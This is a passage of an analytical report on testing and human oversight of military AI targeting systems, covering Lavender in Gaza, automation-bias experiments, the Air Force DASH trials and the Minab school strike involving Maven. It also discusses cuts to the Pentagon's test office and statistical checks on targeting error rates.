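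In a later campaign, the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights (*Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*, Military & Aerospace Electronics). An infrared sensor gave the AI agent its targeting information in real time, so the tests covered more of the targeting chain than tests of flying alone would have.

The guidebook classifies the X-62A as a surrogate, a well-understood aircraft that stands in for the one a force plans to field. It suggests testing first with simulated physics, then on small drones, then on a surrogate fighter and finally on the real aircraft. Results from the surrogate may not carry over completely, because the real aircraft will have different sensors and handle differently.

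### A targeting program goes through the paperwork

The guidebook does not cover decision support, but other Pentagon guidance does. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (June 2026), Lugo and Davis examined whether that guidance would tell a programme office what to do. They devised a hypothetical program that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person, and that runs near the front with poor communications. They took it through the planning phase of the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. For comparison, they did the same with a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

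They rated the guidance in five areas. A rating of "explicit" meant the guidance gave direct instructions, and "partial" meant it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently.

| Area | Rating | What the guidance lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | AI-specific content in the core testing rules |
| Data | Partial | Standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
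| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data and model |
| Updates and monitoring | Partial | Clear triggers for retraining |
| Human oversight | Partial | Standard criteria and review points |

Testing received its rating only because Lugo and Davis counted supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. The core rules are less specific about uncertain outputs and operating envelopes, so an office that misses the supplement could test the targeting program like ordinary software. There were far fewer problems with the flight planner, since existing rules for data, testing and version control mostly suited it.

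The traceability gap also weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from failure-free trials. If the office can't tell which data and model went into the version soldiers are using, it can't tell whether the trials apply to that version. Lugo and Davis point out that it would also have difficulty establishing whether a targeting failure came from a bug, poisoned data or a compromised component.

One analyst with experience of defence acquisition assigned all the ratings, and another might have rated some items differently. The exercise also tested documents rather than practice, which could be better where a capable programme office fills the gaps itself, or worse where a careless one ignores explicit guidance.

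### The cuts to the operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is supposed to notice when a programme has tested badly. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons testing, and made it report to the defence secretary and to Congress rather than to the services that buy the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office.

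Hegseth's memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), bases the reorganization on an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The office was to keep its core legal role with 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, and lose its contractor support within a week. Hegseth put the saving at more than $300 million a year. Before the order, 94 people worked there, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

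A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes. It also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

Democratic critics in Congress cited the audit in a letter to Hegseth that Senator Warren's office (2026) released in August. The letter uses GAO figures showing that the testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 while the programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173, which raised the number of programmes per post from about two to nearly six. GAO found that several factors contributed to the shorter list, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. Some staff also had trouble overseeing programmes for about two months because they had lost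 access to contractor-managed test data.

The letter also quotes GAO's concern that the services might use fast prototyping routes to avoid operational testing. By February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one such route were on the oversight list. A new autonomous weapon developed through this route could get little attention from the office responsible for questioning its test results.

The services do most of the testing themselves, and a smaller office could still concentrate on the riskiest programmes, so the department's position has some merit. But autonomous weapons take unusual expertise to judge, and the department has offered little evidence that 30 civilians are enough. Congress told the office to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of passing its 2026 funding. The office hadn't done so as of May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons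 faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The Pentagon's next budget would make the change lasting. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $348.7 million for operational test and evaluation in 2025, $336.1 million in 2026 and a request for $112.4 million in 2027, a cut of two-thirds in one year. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for 2027, up from $225.9 million. That is nearly 500 times the request for operational testing, though the two budgets pay for different things, and developing and buying drones will always cost more than testing them.

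According to the letter, the office's website also no longer carried any of its unclassified annual reports by 31 July 2026. Those reports had given outsiders a way to follow test results, and the critics asked Hegseth to restore them.

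## Lavender in Gaza and experiments on human checking

Testers have no mature way to measure how well people and machines work as a team, and reports about Lavender, an Israeli program for identifying suspected militants in Gaza, show why that matters. In April 2024 +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, a joint investigation with the news site Local Call, alleged that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each person the program marked before authorising a bombing. The Israeli military rejects this account.

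### What +972 Magazine reported

The investigation relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools. According to them, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers trained it on data about known members, and it looked for the same characteristics in other people. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine". The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

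Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a program on people whom analysts have labelled as members and on others who have no label. The program therefore has no confirmed civilians in its training data, and a civilian who phones the same people as a militant can look much like one. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant.

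For suspected junior militants, the officers described a targeting chain that worked roughly like this:

1. Officers set a threshold, and Lavender marked people who scored above it. At its peak it marked 37,000.
2. An officer checked that the person was male, for example by listening to a recording of his voice, because the groups' military wings have no women.
3. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when the person appeared to have entered the family home.
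4. Officers chose a bomb, usually an unguided one, and compared the expected civilian deaths with a fixed limit. Two officers put the limit in the first weeks at 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.
5. The air force bombed the house.

Lavender was an auxiliary tool at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then authorised its sweeping use, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the program had marked someone. One senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., described doing dozens of 20-second checks a day and having "zero added value as a human".

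A related system, the Gospel, marks buildings and other structures. The Conversation cites an earlier report that it generates targets "almost automatically". Less is known about how it works, but Human Rights Watch notes that the Israeli military has acknowledged the system by name on its website.

### What the military says and what is established

On the evening of 3 April 2024, the day the report appeared, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded that it does not use AI to designate people as targets, according to The Washington Times (2024). In a longer statement to the Guardian, the IDF described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. It said that the database was not a list of people approved for attack, that analysts must examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike.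 It also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

That last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. In it, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a machine learning tool that rated people by their similarity to known militants, and said the unit had used it in Gaza in 2021. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another program built on the same technology. The lecture is good evidence that Israeli intelligence had a scoring tool before the war, but it can't show how officers used one after October 2023.

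Part of the disagreement may arise because the IDF statement describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. But the officers also say the army dropped the requirement for an independent check, which contradicts the statement.

| Subject | +972 Magazine's sources | Israeli military | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Rates people from 1 to 100 | Cross-references intelligence | The 2023 lecture described a scoring tool |
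| Human check | About 20 seconds, to confirm the person is male | Independent examination of every target | No public records of the checks |
| Accuracy | About 90 per cent in an internal sample | No figure in its statement | No public copy of the sample |
| Tracking people to their homes | Routine for junior suspects | Denies a policy of killing tens of thousands at home | Human Rights Watch confirmed that a tool with this function is in use |

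In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a December 2024 Washington Post report and say the claim about seconds is likely to be wrong. They attribute the way officers used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted, but do not investigate this further.

The officers' accounts also differ on dates. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects happened only in the first week or two of the war. But the army reportedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in, and another officer said it was a few weeks before everyone Lavender marked became a target. The officers may have been describing different units, but the discrepancy makes it hard to estimate how many strikes depended on the 20-second check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without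 access to the systems.

### How much a sample of several hundred can show

Suppose the reported sample contained 300 people, of whom 270 were correctly marked. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points either way. The true accuracy for the list from which the staff drew the sample would then probably lie between 86.6 and 93.4 per cent. +972 Magazine doesn't give the exact sample size, but the range would be similar for any plausible reading of "several hundred":

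| Sample size | 95% interval for accuracy | People wrongly marked on a list of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 85.8% to 94.2% | about 2,200 to 5,200 |
| 300 | 86.6% to 93.4% | about 2,400 to 5,000 |
| 500 | 87.4% to 92.6% | about 2,700 to 4,700 |

The central estimate is 3,700 people. Not all of them were necessarily attacked, since 37,000 is the number of people marked, not strikes.

Checking a random sample from the real list was a good way to test Lavender, because the staff reportedly checked people it had flagged during the war itself. The sample was also large enough to show that the list contained many errors. If the report is right, the army knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong and decided to accept that error rate.

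The 90 per cent figure applies to the people on the list, not to Gaza's population. If 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were wrongly marked, they were only about one in 600 of the residents who weren't militants. The list could still be 10 per cent wrong because those residents far outnumbered militants. The same base-rate effect made false alarms so common for the Patriots in 2003.

Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One argued that investigating a junior militant wasn't worth an intelligence officer's time. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. To judge B.'s argument, we would need to know the error rate of analysts doing the same job without Lavender. The legal duty to verify targets also applies to each attack, so a low average error rate across the whole list wouldn't show that officers had met it.

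### What no sample size would settle

A larger sample would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't show whether the checkers had a sound definition of "correct". +972 Magazine describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, while B. took the 10 per cent counted as errors to be people outside its military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants. One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. If 30 of the 270 people the checkers counted as correct were such employees, the error rate by the stricter standard would be 20 per cent, or 7,400 people on a list of 37,000.

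If the checkers relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes and recorded them as successes.

The result also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly marked. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people with weaker scores, 25 per cent of them wrongly marked. The full list contains 2,000 + 4,250 = 6,250 errors, or 17 per cent, which is well outside the sample's interval even though the original check was accurate.

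Finally, Lavender could correctly identify a militant who was not at home when the bomb fell. According to +972 Magazine, officers did not check in real time whether the intended target was in the house, and sometimes the target was not there. Human Rights Watch considers phone location data too inaccurate to establish that a particular person is in a particular place, partly because people in a war change or share phones. If 90 per cent of the people Lavender marked were militants, and 90 per cent of those militants were at home when the tracking software placed them there, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of strikes would hit a house with a correctly identified militant inside, and even those strikes could kill the militant's whole family.

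The reported human check would have caught few of these errors. An officer listening for a woman's voice might notice that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but would not notice if he had given it to his brother.

### Experiments on automation bias

An officer with more time and better information might do much better. To measure the difference, researchers need to give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it.

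Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with some of the aircraft's features hidden and a time limit of either 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been thoroughly tested or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

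Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated switching rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

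Switching includes people who corrected their own mistakes, so it isn't the same as automation bias. Participants also had good reason to listen to advice, because they were barely better than chance at the task. In untimed practice, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues addressed the question more directly by running the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They also examined the easier rounds separately, in which participants could check the advice against a visual guide.

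| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which they switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the AI's advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

The 8.3 and 18.2 per cent figures are the most useful for judging a human check because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right. They also adjust for practice scores, so the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and training with AI helped, but they acknowledge that their experiment can't prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which much happened in AI.

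They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This probably overestimates how often they rejected it, and so how widespread distrust of AI was. The percentage for cadets is a share of 516 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change.

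People sometimes cause harm by overruling a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The cadets' results don't transfer directly to a targeting office, for three reasons. The cadets gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas officers using Lavender reportedly started from its answer. The cadets also had a guide that showed the correct features, but there is no such guide for identifying members of an armed group. Finally, the cadets' AI was wrong about half the time, which should have made them more suspicious of it. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind when automation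 was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. B. similarly said that officers checked Lavender's choices at first but came to rely on it once it seemed to be right most of the time.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, although its advice was no more likely to be right. A 90 per cent accuracy figure could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

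### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, used military personnel and tasks much closer to real targeting. In the second DASH trial, in July 2025, six company teams and one military team built software to choose a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Crews then worked with and without the software. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software took two weeks to develop, produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was "on par" with people in accuracy.

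Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while operators took about 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the software's options weren't viable. For example, it might recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

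The Department of War also reported that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reviewing all of one program's solutions as they arrived would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. Officers would presumably look only at the highest-ranked solutions, so the ranking software would determine what they checked.

In the third trial, later in 2025, the software planned whole courses of action, such as how to strike a distant target or move aircraft from a damaged base. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, reports these results:

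| | People | Best software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Viable and tactically valid plans | 48% | 97% |

These results are impressive, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Some participants were fairly junior, and all had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing material. The company behind the best program had reformatted that material so its software could use it. None of the programs was ready for operational use. The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in the second trial, and organisers added its effects by hand.

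The 97 per cent figure is for the best program, not a typical one. It also comes from comparing software with people, not from testing whether people can catch the software's mistakes. A crew that approved every plan from the best program would have scored 97 per cent, and a crew that checked every plan but found no errors would have scored about the same.

The published results of these trials don't include how often crews accepted a bad recommendation. Henley reports that participants' trust in the software grew during the third trial, but without that rate, there is no way to tell whether the trust was justified. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) doesn't give the rate for the latest trial either, although researchers there collected data on operators' workload.

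Future trials could plant errors in the recommendations to measure what share of the errors crews miss. Estimating that share to within five percentage points would take up to about 385 planted errors, and more if the same few crews saw most of them. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, as reported for Lavender, the trial would need about 3,850 recommendations. Making errors more common would shorten the trial but could also make crews more alert than they would be in war.

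### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, the month after senators wrote to Hegseth about the bombing of a school in Iran, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon could make a lethal attack. Commanders could waive this minimum when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified. Time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

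Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people need time to take in a recommendation, assess the target and intervene. It says they can't build even a minimal understanding of a situation in less than about three seconds, and gain little from additional time after about seven. A legal minimum would also make human approval the default and require the military to justify removing it. The group says five seconds is necessary for human judgment but not sufficient, since operators also need training, good displays and commanders who encourage them to question the machine.

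The evidence for the exact figure of seven seconds is thin. It comes mainly from a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars come to understand the traffic around them and a Canadian military report on telling friendly forces from enemies. A driver can learn most of what matters by looking at the road, but an officer deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group may need to read messages, check a translation and find out who owns a phone. For the officer, the benefit of extra time is unlikely to level off after seven seconds.

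The experiments on automation bias don't support a minimum of five seconds specifically, either. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for their first answer, more than the proposed minimum, and some still followed bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had both less time and more hidden features, so the result can't show how much difference the time made. To choose a minimum, researchers would have to vary only the time.

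The proposal would also do little about the cases that have caused the most concern. A person was already making the decision on Lavender's targets, and the reported 20-second check is four times the proposed minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation uses the Patriot shootdowns among its main examples, but its exemption for time-critical defence would probably cover a Patriot battery. The organisation also says the crew that shot down the Tornado had under ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry put the time at about one minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew fired despite having about 12 times the proposed minimum.

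A minimum review time could still be a useful safeguard for an attack drone that would otherwise give its operator two seconds to object. But a legal minimum could become the usual review time, and supervisors under pressure for more strikes could treat five seconds as proof of an adequate check.

A five-second minimum would barely limit the number of targets either. One officer could still approve 720 an hour and get through a list of 37,000 in about 51 hours. If an analyst spent half an hour on each person, the same list would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for a team of 100. An army that wanted real checks could hire more analysts, accept a slower pace or shorten the list. None of the experiments varied the number of targets, but the arithmetic suggests that a long list reduces the time for checking far more than a five-second minimum would protect it.

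Some evidence suggests that better displays and training could improve human checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. For example, officers could record their own judgment before seeing the machine's score, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. Adding explanations may not help, since those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training, but a proper test would randomly assign similar officers to different courses.

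Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants every military AI system to have a "model card" that records its training data, operating envelope and known failures before the Pentagon awards a contract. The card could include results from tests of how often crews catch planted errors. If crews using a targeting program caught 60 per cent of its errors in five seconds, 85 per cent in 30 seconds and 95 per cent in two minutes, commanders would know how many more errors crews were likely to miss when given less time. Congress could then require a minimum catch rate, and the time allowed would depend on the weapon, the display and the difficulty of the decision.

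## The Maven targeting system and the strike on the Minab school

Extra seconds help an officer only if the officer has accurate information to check the target against. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and an American target database still listed it as a military site. Most of the evidence suggests that this outdated record, which several people had a chance to correct, led to the strike. Many critics blamed AI because the campaign's planners used an AI-equipped program called the Maven Smart System.

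### Maven as a chain

Maven, made by the American software company Palantir, gathers satellite images, radar data, human intelligence and other feeds. It draws on more than 150 feeds, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. Staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven cuts hours or days of work to minutes. It is a decision-support system, because it recommends targets and weapons but a person orders the strike.

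| Step | What the software does | Who should check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Merges imagery, radar, intercepted messages and reports | The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) for target records, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) for imagery |
| Recognition | Picks out objects, mostly unknown or moving ones | Analysts |
| Target list | Suggests targets and helps rank them | Central Command's officers and military lawyers |
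| Language model | Summarises documents and helps identify points of interest | Whoever reads the output |
| Weapon assignment | Suggests munitions and works out fuel | Strike planners |
| Approval | Routes the request through the chain of command | Reviewers in the last 24 to 48 hours, then a commander |

Published accounts are clearest about the records and the final review. The New York Times (2026) reports that Central Command, which ran the war, must check what it receives from the DIA, and that intelligence officers should use NGA imagery to update old DIA records. The accounts are much vaguer about the recognition models and the language model. The judgment of the person reading the screen may be the only check on them.

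The language model was Anthropic's Claude. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents. The New York Times reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. NDTV attributes a similar number to Maven as a whole, so The Decoder may be using Claude's name for the entire system. Claude's role affects how testers would evaluate it, because they would measure a summariser by what it leaves out and a target recommender by how often it is wrong.

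Published accuracy figures for Maven are scarce and old. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The models have probably improved since. But even a perfect tank recogniser would have helped little at Minab, because the base was a deliberate target, which planners choose in advance. According to Albergotti's sources, it probably came from a list that the United States has compiled over decades.

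### The strike and the dead

Classes were under way when the missiles hit. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that two missiles hit the school, while Just Security describes three strikes. The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in the war. Video verified by The New York Times shows another Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door the same day.

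Counts of the dead differ:

- at least 175, most of them children, according to Iranian officials quoted by The New York Times on 11 March
- at least 165 civilians, according to Michigan Public (2026) on 12 March
- at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials quoted by Air Force Times
- 168 children and 14 adults, according to Iranian state media quoted by Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*
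- more than 150, including at least 123 children, according to a September investigation by Bloomberg that Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises
- 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to the Minab prosecutor's final count, which Crust News reports.

The number 168 appears once as a total and once as a count of children, so someone may have mislabelled it. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed and is lower than the early Iranian figures.

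### An old record with a newer note

The school building stood inside the base's perimeter in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school had three public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a marked sports field. According to Bloomberg's investigation, much of this was already visible in an image from 2018. The school also had its own website.

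The DIA's target record still classified the building as military. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, such records are kept in MIDB, a 1980s database that relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and logged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

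*27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* suggests, as an informed guess, that the whole base probably had one entry in the database, with separate aim points for its buildings, and that planners probably copied those aim points into a contingency plan for a war with Iran. If so, correcting the database might not have been enough, because someone would also have had to correct the plan.

The Decoder also reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, a year after the image in which Bloomberg could see painted walls and a football pitch. If both reports are right, the old imagery should have been enough to reveal a school. Newer pictures would have helped only if someone had compared them with the label.

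The United States had made a similar mistake before it had any software like Maven. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

### The checks before the strike

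CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling staff to recheck outdated intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Albergotti's sources were more forgiving, saying that reviewers had little reason to doubt the target because they lacked a comparison of old and new images. Both accounts could be true if commanders saw the alerts and the reviewers didn't. Both come from anonymous sources, and only the Pentagon's records could settle the matter.

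American doctrine includes another safeguard, an optional process called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone at Central Command started the process for this target.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm might also have caught the mistake, but few were left. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders had cut the Pentagon's staff for this work by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site.

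There was little time to check targets once the order came, because American forces struck more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare each target's record with a recent image, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with American commands, though many would have had other urgent work. Deliberate targets are also on a list long before a war starts, so Central Command could have spread much of the checking over the preceding months or years.

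### An investigation without a published report

Battle damage assessment, the last step in the targeting chain, began normally. Cohen reports that the first two stages were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. Commanders did not order the third stage, in which DIA analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence.

An American official told Cohen that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the agencies involved in the strike shouldn't examine their own work, which is a defensible reason. Cohen's other sources said that the two could have run at the same time. They also said that Central Command restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes against Iran. The restriction is the greater worry for assurance, because other targets may have had records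 as old as the school's.

The independent investigators submitted their findings in April. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July Senator Tim Kaine asked why the school had stayed on the target list and what procedures let analysts raise concerns, and he set a deadline of 14 August (Kaine, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The public therefore knows of the findings mostly through leaks.

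A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. According to Crust News, the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime, and considered the failure to update the database worse than negligence. The State Department said it didn't consider the UN report credible.

### What part AI played

In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, a paper for the think tank cep, Küsters and Conradie (2026) call it "increasingly certain" that Claude, used within Maven, identified the school as a target. Their support for this is weak. They cite a Substack post and a Guardian article that disputes the blame placed on AI. According to the summary in Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, the Guardian article traces the error to a DIA database that nobody had updated.

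Officials gave The New York Times a similar explanation in March. They had examined whether AI models were to blame, thought it unlikely, and attributed the strike to human error. Albergotti's sources agreed. But Bloomberg later reported that the Pentagon's investigators had concluded that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

These findings are consistent with AI having made the error easier to miss without creating it. Maven let staff assemble target lists in minutes, and some at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which supplies Maven, told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Staff may therefore have relied on Maven for a check that Palantir didn't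 think it was providing.

It is well established that the American military used Maven in the campaign, that Maven included Claude, and that the building's military label was years out of date. There is no public evidence that a model chose the school, but there is also no public log that would rule out a model moving it up the target list or summarising its record without mentioning the record's age.

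### Testing for a stale record

Every program in this chain could have met its specification. The database could have returned the record as stored, Maven could have displayed it correctly, and the missiles could have hit the coordinates they were given. Ordinary tests might even have counted a recommendation to strike the school as correct, if testers judged the targeting program by whether its recommendations matched the target database.

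The danger grows as records age. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the sites on a target list change to civilian use each year and nobody updates the records. After t years, the share of wrong records is

1 − 0.995ᵗ

| Age of the records | Share now wrong | Wrong entries among 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 5 |
| 7 years | 3.4% | 34 |
| 10 years | 4.9% | 49 |

The real rate of change is unknown, and many sites, such as missile silos, will rarely become schools. But the calculation shows that testing Maven's software once, however thoroughly, can't keep the chain safe, because the data can become less accurate even if the code doesn't change.

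One remedy is to give each record an expiry date, after which the software blocks the target from being passed to planners. The alerts CNN described were only warnings, and commanders could bypass them. A stronger design would require a named officer to give a reason for any exception. The expiry date would also have to depend on the age of the evidence. According to Kaine's letter, the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target, so if each review had reset the expiry date, the record might have looked current even though the judgment behind it was very old.

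Source tracing would address the problem of the analyst's lost note. Each target record would list the images and reports that support it and automatically receive new information about the same location. Staff could test this by entering a harmless practice note in each intelligence tool and timing how long it takes to appear beside the target. A note entered in the tool used in 2019 would never have appeared, so the test would have exposed the gap even if the testers knew nothing about Minab.

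Fresh imagery would help reveal changes that are visible from above, especially if software displays it beside the older picture. Some targeting experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times also want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti, who argues that AI is less likely than people to miss such information. He may be right, but testers should measure how often the chain misses such changes. They could take 200 sites known to have changed use, restore their old records in a copy of the database, and run them through the whole chain at wartime speed. If the chain caught all 200, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate would be about 1.5 per cent for changes of that kind. The chain could still miss a clinic that opened inside a barracks whose exterior had not changed.

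These checks will also raise false alarms. If they flagged one target in ten, staff would have to examine 100 of the first day's 1,000 targets by hand. That would be more manageable than examining all of them, but commanders would need to keep enough analysts.

According to Erfan's summary, Palantir has since given Maven a function that reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies that people missed. The function is aimed at the right problem, but without a published catch rate, it could make staff even more inclined to assume that the software has checked the intelligence.

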